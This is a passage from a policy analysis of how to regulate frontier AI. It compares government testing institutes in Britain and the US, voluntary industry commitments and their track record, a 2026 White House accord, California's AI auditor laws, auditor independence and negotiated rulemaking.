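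Delegation can make a bill easier for blockers to accept, since they don't have to agree on every number in advance. But blockers who expect the agency to tighten the rules will judge the bill by the rules it could lead to. They may insist on limits like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which allows its thresholds to be raised but not lowered. Delegation also achieves little if the agency can't do the work. As of 2024, the British government had set aside £10 million to improve existing regulators' AI capabilities, compared with £400 million for its AI testing institute, according to the Tony Blair Institute.

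The executive can act quickly, as it did with the US restrictions of June 2026, but its rules are the easiest to reverse. President Trump needed nobody's consent to revoke President Biden's order on AI. Repealing a statute requires the consent of many of the same people and institutions that could have blocked its passage, so a strict law can outlast the majority that passed it as long as one of those with the power to block repeal still supports it.

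Executive rules can also be hard for others to build on. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Trump gave a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI risks (TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*). That is quick for a policy review, but the deadline gives officials a reason to put off other decisions until early 2027.

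Britain and the United States have tried the regulator-first sequence the longest. Both began with a technical body that has specialist staff like a regulator's but no regulatory powers.

### Britain built the institute and postponed the law

Britain began with voluntary measures. Before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. That year it also founded the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is a research organisation inside government that tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

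In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that AISI was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and that it needed statutory powers. The Labour government elected that summer had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. According to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, by September officials planned a bill that would make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

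Ministers put off Britain's AI bill in early 2025, reportedly to stay close to the new Trump administration, and postponed it again that summer in favour of a broader bill. In December 2026, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported another delay, because the government now wants an international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own AI law. It plans to pursue one as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) says Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to have a "Manchester compact" signed at a summit in November 2027. If ministers wait for it, Britain will still have no frontier AI law four years after founding AISI.

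AISI still gained a great deal of access and influence without legal powers. It has routinely tested advanced models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Computer Weekly reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan has said the institute works with developers to find and fix flaws before a system is in wide use. The government also listens to the institute. When Burnham warned in November 2026 that AI could outrun human control, he relied on an AISI briefing.

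AISI's access to new models turned out to depend on Washington. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without letting AISI test it, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI's director told members of Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quoted a US official's explanation that "they're American companies". The agreement that the British and American institutes signed in April 2024, which included sharing access to models, didn't prevent this.

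The White House reversed its position in October after Narayan lobbied it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. AISI then began evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But OpenAI and Anthropic had launched several new models on September 22. If they followed the White House's request, any test AISI ran in October came too late to affect those releases. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

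A law might not have saved AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. Britain can make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but Anthropic wasn't offering this one outside the United States. For models that companies do want to sell in Britain, a legal condition would be much stronger than a voluntary agreement, because a developer that refused would lose the British market. A lab could still face conflicting demands if the US government asked for the opposite.

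In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, set out what voluntary cooperation could not guarantee. AISI has no assured access to models before release, no right to hear about incidents, and no power to make a company act when they disagree about whether a model is safe. The lack of that power matters most if AISI finds a serious problem, because the company can read the results and release the model anyway. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

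The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a separate regulator that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and stop a release, while AISI would continue to supply the technical evidence. The Tony Blair Institute had also argued against turning AISI into a regulator, because companies might stop trusting it. However, a separate regulator would need some of the same scarce specialists as AISI.

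Ministers may get some powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, in which the government promised in October 2026 to consider AI measures. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) then reported that the government had tabled a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere and test their systems. If that reading is right and the clause becomes law, Britain could get a form of compulsory testing without passing a frontier AI bill. Members of the House of Lords have proposed other amendments, including three on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

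AISI's success may have made a law less likely. In the agenda-setter model, voluntary testing improves the status quo, so ministers lose less by doing nothing. But fear of upsetting Washington explains the delays at least as well. The decision to seek an international agreement first makes Britain's position harder, because it gives other governments influence over when Britain passes a law. Trump has already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

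### CAISI kept its access and lost its public voice

The American counterpart, CAISI, began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the office and told staff to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security (Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

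Five developers let CAISI test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements by the time the administration renamed the office, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in spring 2026. That is impressive coverage for an office that has never had generous funding and receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. But participation is voluntary, and Meta was not among the five developers CSIS listed in June. CAISI also has no power to delay a release or order a developer to fix the problems it finds.

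The companies had reason to cooperate with CAISI because it gave them expert testing without the threat of a penalty. When officials moved to restrict the office in June 2026, OpenAI and other companies urged the administration to preserve its power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

CAISI's most serious trouble came from its own government. In April 2026, its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job only days when the White House asked him to resign. His successor left after a few months. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order. They also made it take down an announcement of its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI kept testing models, but outsiders could no longer see the results.

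That pause was still in effect in November, when the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the office had no permanent head and that the White House had asked the office's officials to report to it informally. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people think working closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money. Critics worry that officials could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Because the assessments are no longer public, people outside government can't easily check which side is right.

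CAISI needed protection from its own superiors, such as a fixed term for its director and a legal duty to publish its findings. A statute giving it power over developers would not have fixed the problem. AISI has no statutory protection from its superiors either. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2024 that an earlier British body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was less effective because it never became independent as planned.

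### Pick a first move that teaches more than it restricts

In the agenda-setter model, a good first move adds little strictness but changes blockers' minds a lot. Testing does this better than most duties. A law that gave a technical body access to every frontier model on the market, and required it to publish what it found, would put little burden on developers and might rate only a 1 or 2 for strictness. Legislators could learn enough from the results to raise their ideals by more than that. Secret testing lacks this advantage because a governor wouldn't see the results.

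Legal powers could make the labs less open. A company that now shares source code with evaluators might send only what the statute requires once its lawyers are involved. A legislature can reduce this risk by setting a minimum level of access, letting the body negotiate for more, and giving the power to punish to another institution.

Starting small is the wrong choice when blockers are already willing to accept a strict rule. A serious incident can make a governor want a stricter rule overnight, and a sponsor with a bill ready should then ask for most of what the governor would sign. If the sponsor waits, the labs may respond to the incident with new voluntary promises, which would give the governor less reason to sign a strict law. Starting small is also wrong when the danger is so close that a year of testing would come too late. The sponsor then needs an institution that can already give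 orders, usually the executive, and should introduce a bill at the same time so that the rule doesn't depend on who wins the next election.

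## Use voluntary commitments without letting them replace law

Promises from developers are often the easiest place to start because nobody has to pass a bill. They can serve as a tested draft for a later law, but can also persuade people that no law is necessary. In the agenda-setter model, voluntary rules leave a governor with less to lose by vetoing a bill. They can also make campaigning for a law seem less worthwhile. A sponsor who accepts promises therefore needs to know how much companies are likely to offer and whether they will keep their word.

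### When companies police themselves well

Self-regulation works best when companies believe the government will step in if they fail. It also helps if there are few enough companies to watch one another, and if an accident at one would damage them all. Someone outside the company has to inspect it, and a bad result has to have consequences for the company. The American nuclear industry met all of these conditions after 1979, while the chemical industry met only some of them and did much worse.

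In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities feared that another accident at any plant could end the industry, and later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

Every US utility with a nuclear plant joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sent teams, which included engineers from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant every year or two. It kept the grades from the public, but its president showed them, company by company, at an annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives. A poor grade could also raise a plant's insurance costs.

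Peer pressure had limits, as Rees shows with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's board that its managers had still not fixed the problem, and the two top executives left within months. In Rees's account, utilities listened to INPO partly because they knew the NRC could step in if they didn't.

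Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In 1988 the main US chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, and required all its members to sign up. But for the first decade no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association expelled nobody for ignoring them.

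In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared toxic releases from plants owned by members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size and industry. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. A firm could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive improvements to others.

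Later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed results. In one 2013 study, they found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. In another, they found that membership reduced accidents by about 69%. Firms may have focused on preventing accidents because an explosion is public and embarrasses the whole industry, whereas neighbours can't easily see a slow rise in emissions. If AI developers behave the same way, sponsors should worry most about promises that outsiders can't check, such as those about how well a lab protects its model weights.

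INPO is also harder to copy in AI than it looks, because AI labs compete for the same customers. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate territories, so they lost little by letting each other's engineers tour their plants. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that labs could breach antitrust law by sharing safety information directly, so they would need an intermediary.

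### Companies offer just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, 2000) models voluntary rules as a way for companies to stop people from campaigning for a law. Because campaigning costs money and may fail, companies can offer rules weaker than the law, as long as the gap is too small to justify a campaign.

Suppose a strict law is worth 100 to campaigners and the companies' voluntary measures are worth *v*. A campaign for the law costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the voluntary measures stay in place. The expected gain from campaigning is *p*(100 − *v*), which exceeds the cost only if *v* is below 100 − *c*/*p*.

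| Cost of a campaign | Chance of success | Smallest offer that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 40 |
| 10 | 50% | 80 |
| 30 | 75% | 60 |
| 50 | 50% | 0 |

If a campaign for a law costs 30 and succeeds half the time, companies need to offer voluntary commitments worth only 40 to avoid it. If the cost falls to 10, they must offer 80. Campaigners get twice as much at the lower cost, even though no law passes in either case. Once a campaign costs 50, companies can avoid one without offering anything.

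It is reasonable for campaigners to accept 40, because if the companies offered nothing, the campaigners would expect to win 50 and spend 30, for a net gain of 20. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett worked out conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone in the model better off, counting the money saved on politics. But the campaigners' judgement may not match the interests of everyone exposed to the risk, including people in other countries.

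The answer also depends on whether the promise lasts. If companies could credibly threaten to withdraw their measures as soon as a campaign began, an offer of 20 would be enough. But if a promise has only an even chance of surviving, campaigners should count it at half its value, so they would need a promise of 80 to get something worth 40.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea on toxic emissions in US states. Companies cut their releases faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as the model predicts if membership makes organising easier. States with many conservationists may differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

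Survey experiments provide more direct evidence that voluntary programmes reduce demand for law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz surveyed voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can push for environmental rules. They varied whether companies had adopted a voluntary programme, then measured support for stricter government regulation. Fairly modest programmes reduced that support in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

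The result for officials should worry a bill's sponsor, because one might expect professionals to be harder to satisfy with a modest promise. It also suggests that a pledge without prominent companies will reduce demands for law less than one that covers the whole industry. However, people answering a survey about pollution differ from legislators deciding on an AI bill after a serious incident.

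### What AI companies promised and what they did

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises at the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The promises included having outsiders test models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Under the text, the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues, which was useful for anyone who wanted a law.

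*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as well as behaviour. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it gets a zero, though it may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. But a promise that outsiders can't verify gives legislators little reason to do without a law, even if the company is keeping it.

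The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve of the twenty signatories had published by then. Its 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means much of the shortfall was in areas where no company did well.

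Wang and her colleagues assessed whether companies had done what they promised, while Stelling and her colleagues assessed how good the plans were. A lab could follow a weak plan perfectly. Neither score would clearly show whether a lab had broken a promise by doing the right thing too late to matter. In March 2025, for example, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to users weeks before it published the model's safety information. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first release experimental and said it was meeting its commitments.

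By 2026 the federal government was using voluntary arrangements of its own. President Trump's June executive order asked developers for only a month of early access to advanced models. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September the resulting framework was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't assess companies against its terms. The advocacy group ARI and others urged the president to publish it in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

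### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was probably the best-known promise any lab had made. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company said it would pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards had not kept up with the model's capabilities. Other labs later wrote similar frameworks.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops that unconditional promise. Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also promised to publish safety goals in Frontier Safety Roadmaps and to release regular Risk Reports on its models.

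Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for the most capable models without help from governments or the rest of the industry. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped in 2023. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

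The last reason is serious, but it was just as true in 2023. Anthropic gave up the promise as it came closer to having to keep it. The new condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for a company whose rivals are catching up. In its defence, Anthropic was open about the change, and leaving in place a promise it no longer intended to keep would have misled people who relied on it. Outsiders may also learn more from the Risk Reports than they did from the old policy.

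California's SB 53 did not stop the change, because Anthropic had written a separate framework to comply with it. The law lets the company revise that framework too.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) traces how Anthropic's position on outside testing changed. In 2024 the company expected such testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted to experiment first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests and for a power to block or reverse the release of models that failed them. By then Anthropic would no longer promise this kind of restraint alone, but the two positions are consistent because a law would also bind its competitors. Sponsors can use this, since a lab that abandons a promise because its rivals won't follow should find it hard to oppose a law that makes them follow.

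### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is a single page. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor assesses the safeguards, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure managers fix any problems.

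Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. It is also incomplete, because Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

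| | INPO | Responsible Care in its first decade | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US nuclear utility | Members of the main trade association | Six companies |
| Who inspects | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | No outsider | An auditor each company hires |
| Who receives the results | INPO and the other chief executives | The company and its association | A committee of the company's board |
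| Cost of a bad result | Embarrassment before peers, dearer insurance, a regulator that can close the plant | Almost none | No formal penalty |

The accord's outside auditor makes it stronger on paper than early Responsible Care, but it is weaker than INPO in almost every other way. For example, a chief executive whose lab gets a bad report would not have to face rivals who had read it.

At first the accord also had no dates. Officials and signatories agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire its external auditor by the end of December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027. It will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. Some auditors may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards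 for its controls.

The accord may have some indirect legal force. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertises a safety measure and doesn't carry it out may be deceiving its customers, which federal law already forbids. But it is hard to prove in court that a company has broken a vague promise. The FTC's chairman has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors, so he may not help those who want the accord to lead to a statute.

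The accord leaves open the possibility of legislation. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its text: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A legislator could put the four steps into a bill, with a public standard for the auditor and a penalty for failing to hire one. If the signatories opposed the bill, they would have to explain why their rivals shouldn't be required to do what they had already promised to do themselves.

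### Private inspectors under public supervision

Co-regulation, in which the state supervises private inspectors, lies between voluntary promises and a full regulator. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose writers included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to give enough protection. The paper argued that governments also had to see what developers were doing and make sure they met safety standards. Voluntary certification could help with this, but would probably need to be backed by the threat of sanctions or a licensing system.

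Ball proposed a version designed to win developers' consent. The government would authorise several private bodies, with no limit on the number, to certify AI developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing a model. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

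Ball's case for the legal protection starts from how lawsuits work now. Judges and juries decide after harm has occurred how careful a developer should have been, and they can award very different sums for similar harms. By common estimates, victims receive only about half the money awarded, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. He also compares AI with electricity and telephones, whose providers are not normally liable for what criminals do with them. He argues that because people can use intelligence for almost anything, it's hard to say what misuse a developer could not have foreseen.

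A critic could accept all of that and still reject the bargain. The risk of a lawsuit is one of the few threats that make developers careful now. If a lenient private body could remove it, victims would lose a remedy and developers would have less reason to take care. Competition among certifiers could make this worse, since developers could choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but how well they worked would depend on whether officials were willing to discipline a certifier that developers liked.

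California considered this bargain but removed its main incentive. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, sponsored the bill, SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the bill changed. Early on, if a state-approved body had certified a developer's model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption. They later also dropped a proposed state commission, after the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to oversee standards for every industry.

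Governor Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, its methods and its conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending an organization that misrepresents its work or loses its independence. Safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency in working groups.

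No developer has to hire one of these organizations. An audit can count as evidence in a later lawsuit, but it doesn't settle the case. The June version of the bill would also have required the state to publish safety standards for AI systems themselves. The enacted version mainly addresses who is qualified to judge a model, without specifying how safe the model has to be.

SB 813 requires little of developers, so Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, was generous when he said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that it showed California was "taking the lead". But the law does address a real obstacle to audit requirements. The Assembly committee listed four earlier California bills, including SB 53, that had lost an audit requirement before reaching their final form. Business groups had argued that the AI auditing profession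 barely existed and had no common standards or way to discipline its members. If the state creates a qualified profession, opponents of the next audit bill will lose that argument.

The state Senate passed an earlier version of SB 813 by 31 to 7 and the final version by 37 to 0.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell a covered audit without registering. Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Certified accountants are exempt from some of the requirements because their licensing board already supervises them.

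This schedule is slow for a field that changes every few months. An organization approved under SB 813 doesn't file its first annual report until at least a year after approval, so legislators may have little evidence from the system before 2029. Meanwhile, developers will hire auditors under the accord and Illinois will require audits by law, so auditing practices may be well established before California's register opens.

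### Who chooses the examiner?

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor and pays it. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract, and other labs may hear about it. In *Schellman CEO*, an article about a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asked who audits the auditors. She has a commercial interest, since her company sells accredited AI assessments, but the problem is well known in other industries.

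In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to make auditors report more honestly. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half of the 473 plants in their experiment. They paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

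The experiment combined several changes, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring chimney smoke is also much simpler than evaluating a model, and a second technician can repeat the reading. Competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The basic incentive is the same, though, and the Gujarat auditors responded to it quickly.

California has adopted weaker protections. Under SB 813, a developer may pay a verification organization at market rates but can't make the payment depend on the result. That prevents an obvious bribe, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The enacted bill forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit, or to have any interest likely to compromise their independence. An auditor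 could apparently start job talks soon after signing the report.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which the Assembly committee summarised, proposed going further. Governments could license evaluators and pay them directly, or arrange a common fund so that no evaluator depended on one lab. Evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and the most capable models. They would publish their own reviews, including any disagreement with the lab's conclusions, and would generally be free to publish any findings that weren't confidential.

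The common fund looks like the best first step. Six labs could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and a public body could assign the evaluators. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model and some of them already work for one of the labs. A sponsor could start by letting each lab reject one proposed evaluator without giving a reason, then have a government institute repeat a sample of the tests. Labs would still have some say in who tests their models, but they couldn't keep rejecting evaluators until they got a lenient one.

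### Keep the law moving while the promises run

A sponsor who welcomes a pledge should immediately write down what would count as keeping it. For the accord, that could mean asking each company on February 1, 2027 who its auditor is, what the auditor may examine, which standards its controls must meet, and whether the board committee has met. Any company that has kept the pledge can answer within a day. Asking also creates a public record that a legislative committee can use later, whatever the companies answer.

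The pledge should say when it ends. The 2023 commitments, for example, were to last until regulation took over. The pledge should also require companies to give notice, ideally 60 or 90 days, before weakening it, so that legislators have time to respond.

Above all, supporters of a law shouldn't disband once they have a promise. In the model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, companies offer 80 when a campaign costs 10. If the campaigners then let their staff go and stop meeting legislators, and starting again would cost 30, the companies can cut their measures to 40 without making a new campaign worthwhile. Supporters can hold the offer at 80 by keeping a bill drafted, with a sponsor in each party and a coalition that still meets. Legislators can then also vote within weeks if a company breaks its promise.

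## Negotiate the text with the parties it will bind

Even a well-drafted law leaves practical questions open, such as how much of a model an auditor may see and who may read the findings. Frontier developers know the most about these questions and would also gain the most from lenient answers. Officials who write the rule with developers may get one that works and that developers accept, or one that requires very little of them.

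American agencies have negotiated some of their rules with affected parties since the 1980s, and researchers have compared the results with ordinary rules. The European Union later involved nearly a thousand participants in drafting its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

### How negotiated rulemaking works

A US agency normally writes a proposed rule by itself, publishes it, collects written comments and issues a final version. By the time companies see the text, officials have made up their minds about much of it. In 1982 Philip Harter, an expert on administrative law, recommended that agencies and affected parties try to agree on the proposal before publication. The Federal Aviation Administration was the first agency to try this, in 1983, for rules on flight crews' working hours. Congress set out a standard procedure in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. Democrats and Republicans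 have both supported the idea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*.

Suppose Congress told the Commerce Department to require outside audits of frontier models. Under the U.S. Code's *Negotiated Rulemaking Procedure*, the department could first hire a convener, an impartial person who finds out whom the rule would affect, talks to them and reports on whether negotiation is feasible. For an audit rule, the convener would probably interview labs, testing companies, security agencies and independent researchers. The department would learn early if one of them was unwilling to compromise.

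Next, the department would decide which interests need a seat. The act defines an interest as several parties with a similar point of view or stake, so five labs wouldn't automatically get five seats. Labs that keep their models' weights private might share one representative, and labs that release them might share another. The department would publish its list of interests and proposed members with a timetable. Anyone who felt left out would have at least 30 days to apply for a seat.

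The committee usually has no more than 25 members, at least one of whom represents the agency, and it generally meets in public. Members pay their own costs, but the agency can cover travel, technical help and reasonable pay for someone who can't afford to take part and whose interest would otherwise go unrepresented. An impartial facilitator chairs the meetings. The agency can nominate the facilitator, but the committee must approve the choice, and the agency's own negotiator can't serve in that role.

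Consensus means that every interest on the committee agrees, unless the members choose another definition. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) summarises interviews with people who had negotiated rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). About half said consensus had meant unanimity in practice, and 36% said it had meant something looser, such as a text that people could live with. Under the looser definition, a member can object to one clause and still accept the whole package.

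If the committee agrees, it sends the agency a draft rule. If it agrees on only part of the rule, it can send that part and leave the rest to the agency. The agency must still publish a proposal and take comments from everyone, as it would for any other rule. Courts give a negotiated rule no more deference than any other.

### Would an AI audit rule qualify?

The act lists seven things an agency must consider before it sets up a committee.

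| What the agency must consider | Fit for an AI audit rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a need for a rule? | Good | Labs that signed the White House accord choose their own auditors, with no common public standard |
| Will it significantly affect a limited number of identifiable interests? | Mixed | There are few developers, but a disaster could hurt almost anyone |
| Can a balanced committee represent those interests and negotiate in good faith? | Mixed | Nobody obviously speaks for the public |
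| Is consensus likely within a fixed period? | Mixed | Experts disagree about what safety tests prove |
| Can the agency avoid unreasonable delay? | Poor | Negotiated rules have often taken about two years |
| Does the agency have the resources, and will it commit them? | Poor | CAISI, the obvious office for the job, has a small budget |
| Will the agency base its proposal on the consensus, as far as the law allows? | Uncertain | The White House could overrule the department |

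The best reason to negotiate is that there are only a handful of developers, so each can send someone with the authority to make a deal. They will also meet the same officials again over their next models, so a developer that bargains in bad faith may suffer for it later.

The public is much harder to represent. People who each face a small chance of disaster don't usually form an association and hire a lawyer. An advocacy group can negotiate on their behalf, but it answers to its own members and donors. The department could add organisations with something specific to lose to the negotiations, such as the hospitals and electricity companies that would have to cope with an AI-assisted cyberattack.

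The science also makes agreement difficult. Participants in the EPA negotiations said they had settled nearly 80% of issues through bargaining or by looking at objective data, but AI evaluators often lack data that would settle an argument. If a model fails a dangerous task, one evaluator may conclude that it can't do the task and another that nobody has prompted it well enough. A committee could still vote for a safety threshold, but that wouldn't make the threshold right.

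Negotiations would do better to cover how audits work, including auditors' access to models and the handling of trade secrets, and leave technical thresholds to the agency. EPA's experience supports this. Among participants in its negotiated rulemakings, 58% said the issues had included compliance and implementation, compared with 39% of those in ordinary rulemakings.

Delay is the most serious problem. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, examined all 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996. They took 835 days on average, with a median of 651. The rule on drawbridge opening times in Chicago took 179 days, while EPA's rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides took nearly seven years. If the Commerce Department announced an audit negotiation in January 2027 and took the average time, it would finish in April 2029. By then Illinois would have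 required audits for more than two years.

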